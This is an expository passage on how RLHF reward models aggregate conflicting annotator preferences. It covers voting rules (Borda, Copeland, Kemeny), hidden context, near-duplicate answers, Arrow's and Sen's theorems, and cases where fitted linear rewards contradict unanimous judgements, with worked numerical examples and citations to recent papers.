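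### Averaging annotators' preferences

Linear reward models have the same geometry. They score a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness. If each annotator has her own weights, those who prefer one response to another fill one side of a plane in the space of weights. Applying the theorem to these models is an inference, since the works above don't discuss them. If annotators' weights have a log-concave density, a reward model that uses their average weights never contradicts more than 63.2% of annotators on any pair of responses, including pairs that nobody has compared.

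This protection fails when annotators are polarised. If 70% of annotators give length a weight of −1 and the other 30% give it +3, the average weight is +0.2. The averaged model then ranks the longer of two otherwise equal responses higher, although 70% of annotators prefer the shorter one.

The example also shows that the average depends on the scale of the weights. If scores have no part common to everyone, tripling all of an annotator's weights leaves her preferences unchanged but triples her influence on the average. One can set a common scale by fixing the weight of a feature that everyone values, such as accuracy, at 1. The theorem then requires the distribution of the remaining weights to be log-concave. Another choice of scale could produce a different mean voter from the same preferences.

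A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all annotators' comparisons may not recover their average weights, even when the weights have a log-concave density. Suppose length is the only feature, and every comparison is between two responses that differ in length by one unit. Annotators' weights follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, shifted down by 9, so the average weight is +1 but 59% of annotators have negative weights. If each annotator answers according to a Bradley–Terry model with her own weight, the longer response wins about 41% of the comparisons. The single model fits that share with a length weight of −0.35, so it scores shorter responses higher even though the average weight favours longer ones.

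The pooled model and the average differ because choice probabilities level off. An annotator with a weight of 5 picks the longer response more than 99% of the time. One with a weight of 20 can hardly pick it more often, but adds four times as much to the average. In this example the pooled model matches the majority's preference, while the average goes against the preference of 59% of annotators, which the theorem allows.

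To compute the average itself, developers would have to estimate each annotator's weights separately. That takes many answers from each annotator, because even an error-free answer shows only which side of one plane her weights are on.

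## What a reward model does when annotators disagree

Developers usually pool all the comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry model rather than estimating each annotator's weights. With unlimited data and an unconstrained score for each response, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda score, as proved earlier, so it gives the same ranking as a vote among the annotators under Borda's rule.

Suppose the five voters are annotators, and A, B and C are answers to one prompt. The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings, with colours as the items, and calls the result counterintuitive. Borda's rule still respects unanimity, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. Reward functions with fewer free parameters can lose even that guarantee, as the next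 section explains.

### Which answers the model is compared on

The Borda score weights each opponent by how often it comes up, and the opponents usually come from the language model. As noted earlier, B beats A in the running example only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Suppose an early version of the language model produces C 40% of the time and a later version 10% of the time. Retraining the reward model on the later version's answers moves A above B, even though no annotator has changed her mind.

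Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the common criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The last step of training can turn a small lead in score into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The fitted scores in the running example are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. If the original model gives each answer a third of the time, the trained model gives B 51% of the time at β = 1, 82% at β = 5 and more than 95% at β = 10. At β = 10 it gives A less than 5% of the time, although three of the five annotators rank A first.

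The result also depends on who the annotators are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy doesn't optimise society's preferences.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity or instructions, the day of the week or a momentary lapse.

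In their example, the hidden context is family income. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

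Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. If the low-income customers gained only 2 units, mentioning it would bring an average loss of 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even if there are unlimited comparisons.

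The reward model's ranking can also differ from the ranking by average utility when every pairwise majority agrees with the latter. In the running example, suppose the three annotators who rank A first value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other two value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A has the highest average utility, then B, then C, and each pairwise majority agrees with that order, but the reward model still puts B first.

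This happens because an annotator's contribution to a response's Borda score depends only on the share of other responses she likes less. The 9-point gap between A and B and the 1-point gap between B and C each count as one step in her ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that such a rule gives too little weight to the low-income students, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

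They also show that the learned order does match average utility when hidden context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution, as in Thurstone's model. Annotators' carelessness may roughly fit this description, but family income does not, because it changes the value of information about grants far more than the value of most other content.

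In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 always had utility a, while one at or above 0.8 had utility 2a or 0 with equal probability, so every option's average utility was equal to its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility. Option 0.9 has no higher a Borda score than option 0.4, because half the time it loses to every option below 0.8.

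### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, response a has a normal distribution with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ, and the model fits

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)).

The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced utility values. In both versions, a wide distribution suggests that the response's value depends on something missing from the model's input.

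They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that combines two kinds of comparison. For half the pairs, annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half they chose the more harmless reply. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no information about which instruction applied to each pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often its scores matched annotators' judgements of which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions in the table rank each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

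| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

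Harmful replies often answer the question, so helpfulness labels raise their scores. Adding those labels to the harmlessness labels raised the standard model's error rate on jailbreaks from about 4% to 25%. But the model trained on harmlessness labels alone predicted helpfulness no better than chance.

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model until the researchers ranked responses cautiously. The best version then had roughly half the standard model's error rate but lost two percentage points in helpfulness. It still preferred the harmful reply more than three times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. These results are for the reward models themselves, and the researchers did not train chatbots against them.

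The method was more convincing as a way to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in utility the responses explain. In the version that uses a normal distribution, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The categorical version's figures were lower but followed the same pattern (63%, 53% and 41%). A developer could therefore notice that a dataset mixes standards even if nobody recorded which standard applied to each pair. The method can't show whether the cause is carelessness or a real difference in values.

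The model trained only on helpfulness matched 72.6% of annotators' choices. This figure doesn't measure how often annotators agree with each other, because some of the mismatches are the model's errors.

Caution is also awkward in the grant example, because a cautious rule's choice depends on which option is given a value of 0 for every student. If other content is worth 0, information about the grant is worth −1 at worst, so the rule leaves it out. If grant information is worth 0, leaving it out is worth +1 to the high-income students and −20 to the others, so the rule includes it. Every student would make the same choice under both descriptions, so comparisons between the two options can't show which description to use.

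### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Developers sometimes ask several annotators about the same pair and record only the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers do this in many prominent deployments and treat the minority votes as noise. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by Copeland score, because each response's total is now the number of majorities it wins.

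For the five annotators, this puts A first. The developers have changed the winner without changing the model or the loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. A now wins every comparison, so its score is finite only if the fit penalises large scores. For the earlier eleven voters, whose majorities form a cycle, each answer wins one comparison, and the fit gives all three the same score.

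With majority labels, a Condorcet winner also stays first however often each opponent is sampled, because it wins its comparison with every other response.

Majority voting gives a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote the same label. If the annotators are checking whether some code runs, this is a reasonable way to remove mistakes, though a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a narrow one. If the votes express different tastes or needs, majority voting removes the minority's preferences from the data, so the 80% opposition in the grant example is recorded as 100%.

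### When each pair has only one label

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can pass over a Condorcet winner. Their explanation is that usually only one annotator judges each pair. Each response's recorded share of the votes for a pair is then always 0% or 100%, so the single label is also the majority label. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score in the fitted reward model. When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend converting the votes to majority labels, which gives the same guarantee.

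One label per pair is realistic, but the guarantee then applies to the recorded votes, not the annotators' actual preferences. Suppose we pick one of the five annotators at random for each pair. B always beats C, so B is the recorded Condorcet winner whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time. A beats both B and C only 36% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the three labels form a cycle. A, the true Condorcet winner, is therefore less likely than B to be the recorded one.

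A single label can be unreliable even when most annotators agree. If two randomly chosen annotators agree about a pair 70% of the time, about 82% of annotators hold the majority preference, so a single label contradicts it about 18% of the time.

The guarantee is also weak when each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that this happens when a language model writes a new pair of responses each time. The guarantee then means only that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, as it would under any sensible rule.

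A reward model also has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it must treat similar comparisons alike. Suppose a thousand prompts each have one answer of kind A, one of kind B and one of kind C, with a single label for each pair. If the model can distinguish only the kinds, it has to fit about 600 wins for A over B, 600 for A over C and 1,000 for B over C. It then ranks B first, as Borda's rule does. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately could avoid this result, but only by memorising labels that depend on who happened to judge each pair.

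Finally, a Condorcet winner has to exist. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the result for a growing number of annotators. That can't be true in general, because with three responses and every ranking equally likely, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 9% as annotators are added. A Condorcet winner can also exist even when weaker responses form a cycle.

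Xiao and colleagues don't consider majority consistency sufficient. They also propose a criterion of fairness between groups with conflicting preferences, and show that RLHF fails it.

### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the annotators first compare only A and B, and A leads by 3 votes to 2. Each added copy of C then gives A 3 more votes and B 5 more. One copy puts B ahead by 7–6, and ten copies put B ahead by 52–33.

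Copies of B have the opposite effect. Suppose there is one version each of A and C and four versions of B, which tie with each other. A then has 15 votes and each version of B has 14.5. A leads because C is now only a sixth of the answers. Developers could therefore push an answer out of first place by sampling more paraphrases of it.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any score and gives the two nearly equal scores. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property. Their alternative gives each response a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. It then minimises

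−Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x beats y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²,

where P(x beats y) is the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and the last term penalises large scores.

For example, suppose the space is a square, with sampled responses at three of its corners. The two at opposite corners each have a weight of 37.5%, and the third has 25%. If a fourth response is added close to one of the opposite corners, it and its neighbour have a combined weight of 42%, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 34% and 24%. The near-duplicates mostly share the weight that the original response had, so the order of the responses changes little.

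The new loss ranks responses by their weighted win rates. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, any copies of C share C's third. B's weighted win rate is then 63% and A's is 57%, however many copies there are, if a comparison between identical answers counts as a tie.

The method requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Suppose the responses lie on a line, with A at 0 and C at 1. If B is at 0.4, C has a weight of 30% and B comes first. If B is at 0.7, C's weight falls to 15% and A comes first. Developers would usually take these positions from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for each text. Two embeddings could therefore produce different winners from the same votes.

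The guarantee also assumes that annotators feel much the same about responses that are close together in the embedding. This should hold when a synonym replaces an adjective, but adding the word "not" might reverse what annotators think of a sentence while moving it only a short distance.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the standard loss, adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average scores hardly changed. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim to know how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair. When each response appears only once, they suggest grouping similar responses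 first.

### Do Arrow and Sen rule out alignment?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, but argues that choosing representative annotators would not make RLHF democratic. By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining annotators' rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI democratically.

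Suppose 30% of annotators rank answer 1 over 2 over 3, 45% rank 2 over 3 over 1, and 25% rank 3 over 1 over 2. Answer 2 wins under plurality voting, but answer 1 wins a runoff between the top two by 55–45. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) Two companies could therefore collect identical votes and train different models because they used different voting rules. Mishra wants developers to disclose their rule in each model's documentation or agree on a common one.

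The second part of the argument uses Amartya Sen's theorem about personal rights. Sen held that some choices belong to one person, such as what colour to paint her own walls. He proved that no rule can handle every combination of individual preferences, respect unanimous preferences and let each of two people decide between even one pair of options.

Mishra adapts one of Sen's examples to three chatbot answers: "party X is fascist", "party X is not fascist" and a neutral answer. The first annotator ranks neutral over "fascist" over "not fascist", and the second ranks "not fascist" over neutral over "fascist". But these rankings don't produce the conflict, because giving the answer "not fascist" respects the second annotator's right to choose between it and the neutral one, and there is no other answer that both annotators prefer.

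The conflict does appear if the second annotator ranks "fascist" over "not fascist" over neutral. Suppose the first annotator may decide between "fascist" and neutral, and the second between "not fascist" and neutral. The first chooses neutral, which excludes "fascist", and the second chooses "not fascist", which excludes neutral. Both prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", so unanimity excludes "not fascist" too, and no answer is left.

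It is unclear why either annotator should have a private right over an answer that everyone receives. Sen's theorem fits better if each user has her own version of the chatbot and people also care about what other users' versions tell them. Mishra's proposal to build models for particular groups would then protect private choices but would sometimes override a unanimous preference. Sen's theorem shows only that each rule runs into this conflict for some set of preferences, so it doesn't support Mishra's claim that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way.

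Arrow's theorem still leaves developers many rules to choose from. The standard reward model, like Borda's rule, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maskin's defence of giving up this condition is weaker here than in elections, because developers choose both the rule and the answers to compare.

Richer feedback can also solve this problem if it puts annotators on a common scale. Halpern and colleagues mention ratings and the time an annotator takes to decide as possible evidence of how strongly she feels. But one annotator may simply use more extreme ratings or read faster than another.

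Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists single-peaked preferences among the ways to escape Arrow's theorem. Annotators who differ only in how long they want an answer to be would have such preferences. The standard fit gains little from this because it follows Borda's rule. Developers would have to use majority labels or another majority-based method to benefit.

Another reply, from *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), is that the two settings differ too much for the classical theorems to apply directly. Arrow's voters rank every item, whereas annotators compare a few answers and the reward model must extend their judgements to new answers, prompts and users. These differences limit what Mishra can conclude from Arrow's theorem alone, but they don't remove the obstacle, because the theorem still rules out any method that meets all of Arrow's conditions whenever it has complete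 rankings.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, that developers should draw on voting theory when feedback conflicts. They considered robustness to clones desirable because chatbot answers are often very similar, and pointed out that Borda's rule lacks it.

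The strongest reason for developers to choose a rule openly is that they can't avoid having one. Pooling the votes gives them Borda's rule, and cleaning up the labels first gives them Copeland's. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest auditing trained systems against the conditions of voting theory, which would at least show which rule a developer has adopted.

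Changing the loss function is another way to change the rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses to imitate Copeland's and Kemeny's rules. Training adjusts a model in small steps, so a loss has to respond smoothly to small changes in the scores, whereas counting wins or disagreements does not. Let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if she prefers the second. The Kemeny-style loss for one comparison is

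σ(−yΔ/τ).

When τ is small, this is close to 0 if the scores agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they contradict her. The total over all comparisons is then roughly the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises. For the five annotators, the ranking with the fewest disagreements is A, B, C, which has four.

The Copeland-style loss is

−y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²,

where β here controls how quickly the loss levels off as the gap in scores grows. An and colleagues prove that, for any pair considered alone, this loss gives the higher score to the majority's choice. With three or more responses, however, one set of scores has to serve every pair, and the result need not be Copeland's. When β is very large, the first term is −1 for each comparison that the scores agree with and +1 for each that they contradict. The total is lowest for the order with the fewest disagreements,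 which is again Kemeny's. For the eleven voters with a cycle, it would choose A, B, C, although Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. When β is very small and every pair has equally many comparisons, the loss produces Borda's order instead.

An and colleagues also prove that their scores approach a Copeland count in the limit, but this count takes its wins from the fitted scores rather than from the annotators' votes. Majority labels are still the more direct way to get Copeland's rule, if developers can collect several votes per pair.

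Both losses become nearly flat once the scores of two responses are far apart, so training may get stuck on a poor order. This is unsurprising for the Kemeny version, since finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. An and colleagues do not claim that training will find the best scores, and they tested the losses only on synthetic data.

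## Why a fitted reward can contradict a unanimous judgement

If a reward model can give each response any score, the Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda's rule and never reverses a unanimous preference. Real reward models can't do this, because they score all responses with the same limited set of parameters. Correcting one response's score therefore also changes the scores of others, and the best overall fit can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

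### Scores that share weights

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which Luise Ge and colleagues published in 2024, studies the simplest case, the linear reward models described earlier, under the name linear social choice. The features x of each response are fixed, and a model with weights θ gives it the score

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … .

Annotators rank responses in the same way, each with her own weights.

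A linear reward can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which A, B and C have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them C, B, A and a negative weight ranks them A, B, C. No weight produces B, C, A, the ranking of the two minority voters in the running example.

Ge and colleagues apply two tests. Unanimity requires the model to score one response above another if every annotator prefers the first. If the majority results form a complete ranking that some weights can produce, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce that ranking.

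### A 5–0 vote that the fit reverses

The paper's counterexample has six responses: A, B, C and a close copy of each. In the version below, three annotators have weights (1, 3) and two have weights (−1, 0). The last three columns give each response's score.

| Response | Features | Three annotators | Two annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
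| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The published proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), which would put C above C′. As Nasipuri and colleagues note, the proof contains a wrong weight vector, but correcting it preserves the result.)

The two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs and agree only that C′ is better than C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 75 judgements has weights of about (0.22, 0.09), which put C above C′. This ranking fails both tests, because it contradicts the unanimous judgement and differs from the majority's order of A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, which the weights (1, 3) would produce.

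Without the copies, the annotators split 3–2 on each pair among A, B and C, and the two groups' rankings are exact opposites, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A differs from B only by 1 in the first feature, so the first weight must be 0.27. B differs from C by 1 in both features, so the two weights must add up to 0.27, and the second must be 0. C′ scores higher than C only if the second weight is more than twice the first, so these weights do not put C′ above C.

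The unanimous vote pulls the weights in the right direction, but weakly. Each vote pulls on the weights in proportion to the distance between the two responses' features, multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite answer. A and C are twenty times as far apart as C and C′, so when all the weights are zero, the 3–2 vote between A and C pulls four times as hard as the 5–0 vote between C and C′. Respecting the unanimous vote would worsen the fit very little, since the judgements are only about 4% more probable under the fitted weights than under the best weights that score C and C′ equally.

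Adding annotators makes the reversal more likely. Suppose they are drawn at random from a large population that splits 60–40 between the two sets of weights, and each ranks all six responses. The fit reverses C and C′ about 60% of the time with five annotators, about 91% of the time with a hundred, and almost always with a thousand. Small samples sometimes avoid the reversal because, by chance, they split nearly evenly, include more people from the population's minority than from its majority, or include only people who agree.

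The error also affects responses that are not near-copies. Every annotator would prefer a new response with features (−4, 2) to C, but the fitted model scores it 0.70 below C. If developers then train a language model on this reward with β = 10, the odds of it producing C rather than the new response rise by a factor of about 1,100.

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers much more than the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the fit minimises the total of some loss ℓ(x) over all votes, where x is the rejected response's score minus the preferred one's. If ℓ can fall below ℓ(0), and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing, there are responses and annotators for which the fit fails both tests. The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + eˣ), meets these conditions, as do the exponential and hinge losses common in machine learning and the loss for Thurstone's model. Ge and colleagues also show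 that choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements, as in Kemeny's rule, can violate unanimity when the choice is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

### More flexible models

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that no fixed level of flexibility in the reward model is enough to prevent the fitted reward from contradicting a unanimous judgement.

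One explanation for the failure is that the size of the model's weights is limited. The smallest example has only one annotator, so there is no disagreement. Her weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). If the model's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts almost all of that length on the first feature, which separates the distant response from the other two. The model then reverses her ranking of the two that are close together. Without the limit, it could avoid this error by making its weights very large in the annotator's direction. When annotators disagree, the error can occur without an explicit limit, because large score differences worsen the fit on every disputed pair.

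Hollender and Kraiczy give an example for reward functions that are polynomials of a fixed degree. Two thirds of the annotators care only about the first feature and one third only about the second. Both groups prefer higher values, so everyone prefers, for example, a response at (0.001, 0.001) to one at (0, 0). The other responses have more of the first feature but less of the second, so the groups disagree about them. Hollender and Kraiczy place these responses so that the best-fitting polynomial is close to −x₁ − x₂. This polynomial fits the disputed votes well, but it falls when either feature rises, so it ranks (0, 0) above (0.001, 0.001) and contradicts the unanimous judgement.

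The example needs four responses for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore avoid the contradiction on any given set of responses, but it can still fail on a larger set. The paper proves a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters stay within a suitable bound. It conjectures that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

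*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* considers the effect of more detailed features when majority preferences form a cycle. It splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that make different responses look alike, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of scores can match.

Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two thirds of annotators prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A model that sees only the first feature can't distinguish 1 from 3, and its best prediction for every pair is 50%. Adding the second feature separates all three responses, but the best prediction is still 50% because the preferences form a cycle. The loss is the same size, but it is now agreement cost instead of embedding loss.

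In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A model that can leave the extra features unused can always fit at least as well as it did without them, so the increase in loss beyond that number presumably comes from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect training.

### Changing the comparisons

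Hollender and Kraiczy also found conditions under which linear rewards do respect unanimity. The differences between compared responses must all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two annotators must have weights that point in different directions. The loss must be convex, never decreasing and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is. The guarantee then covers every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody has compared.

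With comparisons spread this evenly, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the model's weight vector and its angle to the annotator's own vector, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the model reversed some unanimous preference. Tilting its weight vector towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing its length, could then reduce its angle to every annotator's vector and so lower every annotator's loss. The original weights therefore can't have been the best fit.

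Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between feature vectors by its length before fitting. In the six-response example, this changes the fitted weights to about (0.03, 0.92), which puts C′ above C and reproduces the majority's whole order. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the directions in the example are far from evenly spread. To even them out, developers would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. Evenly spread directions aren't enough on their own, because Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-feature example in which the fit fails when the lengths vary.

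Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when comparisons are perfectly even. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether consistency is desirable in that setting. If 51% of annotators share one weight vector and 49% share another, consistency requires the model to adopt the first group's weights exactly, and a shift of two percentage points would require it to switch completely to the second group's. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise, such as the mean of the annotators' weights, which always respects unanimity. In the six-response example, the mean is (0.2, 1.8).

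### Rules that enforce the tests

Majority labels turn the unrestricted fit into Copeland's rule. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to these labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency for almost any non-decreasing loss. But the fit can violate unanimity, as can every other linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest. Sometimes no weights can match all the majority results, so the rule has to overturn at least one. Since it can't distinguish a 3–2 result from a 5–0 result, it may overturn a unanimous one.

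Their own rule treats unanimous results separately:

1. Find each response's Copeland score, and list every pair on which the annotators are unanimous.
2. Take the response with the highest Copeland score. Check whether some weights would rank it first and also respect every unanimous preference. If not, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
3. Fix the first response that passes at the top of the ranking.
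4. Fill each remaining place in the same way, keeping the places already fixed.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The six responses have Copeland scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the majority's order. The weights (1, 3) produce that order and are consistent with the unanimous vote, so the rule returns the majority's order.

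The rule satisfies both tests. If a majority ranks a response first, the rule does too, and moving the winner up on some ballots never makes it lose. However, two groups whose ballots give the same ranking separately may give a different one when combined. The rule also assumes that linear weights explain every annotator's ranking. If they don't, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

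Nasipuri and colleagues avoid that assumption by adding a separate adjustment to each response's linear score. In the one-feature example, a weight of 1 gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, and adding 1.001 to B's score produces the order B, C, A. Their linear program finds the weights and adjustments that satisfy every majority preference, including every unanimous one, with the smallest total adjustment. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one.

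The adjustments don't help with new responses, for which only the weights are available. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each preference that the weights alone don't satisfy, proportional to the shortfall.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a question. They sampled 500 questions and used a standard language model to turn each statement into 768 features. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed the annotators' preferences, with all 768 features and after compressing them into fewer.

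| Features | Unanimous pairs: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs: linear program | Other majorities: Bradley–Terry | Other majorities: linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |

With all 768 features, the linear program did far better than Bradley–Terry on both measures. With fewer features, it still reversed fewer majorities overall but more unanimous preferences. The second version balances all these errors against each other and gives unanimous pairs no priority.

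These figures probably overstate the method's advantage. They count errors on the same comparisons the researchers used for fitting, so they don't show how well the weights would predict preferences about new statements. The researchers also kept every Bradley–Terry weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the fit after at most 100 steps. The linear program had the same weight limit, but it needed only tiny gaps between scores, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit may have needed larger weights. By Hollender and Kraiczy's argument, limiting the weights can itself cause reversals.

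### Constructed cases and real reward models

The proofs show that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that their rule outperforms existing methods. The counterexamples also depend on carefully placed responses and on features that stay fixed while the model learns.

The deliberation data are the best evidence here that reversals also happen without such careful placement. The error rates imply that roughly 760 of the 3,000 pairs were unanimous, and that Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of them when it had all the features. If the annotators had chosen at random, only about 6% of pairs would have been unanimous, so most of the unanimous votes probably reflect real agreement. But a pair on which five people agree might still divide a much larger group, so unanimity applies to fewer pairs as the group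 grows.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the test matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, like those Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses to judge responses. A model that fails the test could then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

Large reward models usually learn their features along with their scores, and none of these works measures how often such models reverse unanimous judgements. Learning the features might help, because training could move C and C′ further apart. More features also help, because a linear reward with d features can give any scores to as many as d + 1 responses if their feature vectors are affinely independent, and the fit then follows Borda's rule. But the 500 questions already had 1,500 independent gaps between scores and only 768 weights to fit them, and a reward model for general use has to score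 far more responses. Joint training also does not reliably find the best features, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

Responses that differ only by a word such as "not" can have similar features but very different meanings, which puts them at particular risk of a reversal. Developers could look for these reversals by collecting several judgements on each such pair and checking whether the trained model agrees with the unanimous ones.

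## Average welfare and policies chosen by pairwise majorities

Suppose developers want the response with the highest average utility across all users. A reward model flexible enough to avoid reversing unanimous votes still ranks responses by Borda score, and the earlier example about student grants showed that votes can favour a response with lower average utility. In that example, annotators always picked the response they preferred. Real annotators are less consistent, probably more so when they like two responses almost equally. Votes would then depend partly on how strongly people feel, which could help developers find the response with the highest average utility.

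### Equal votes, unequal benefits

Suppose each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she chooses response x over response y with probability

σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))).

This is a Bradley–Terry model with her own scores, and η measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. She picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time at η = 1, 99.3% at η = 5 and almost always at η = 10. If she answered every question many times with independent errors, we could work out all the differences between her utilities from how often she picked each response over the others.

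Developers more often get one answer each from many people, and those answers reveal much less. Take two groups of annotators with η = 10:

| | Share of annotators | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
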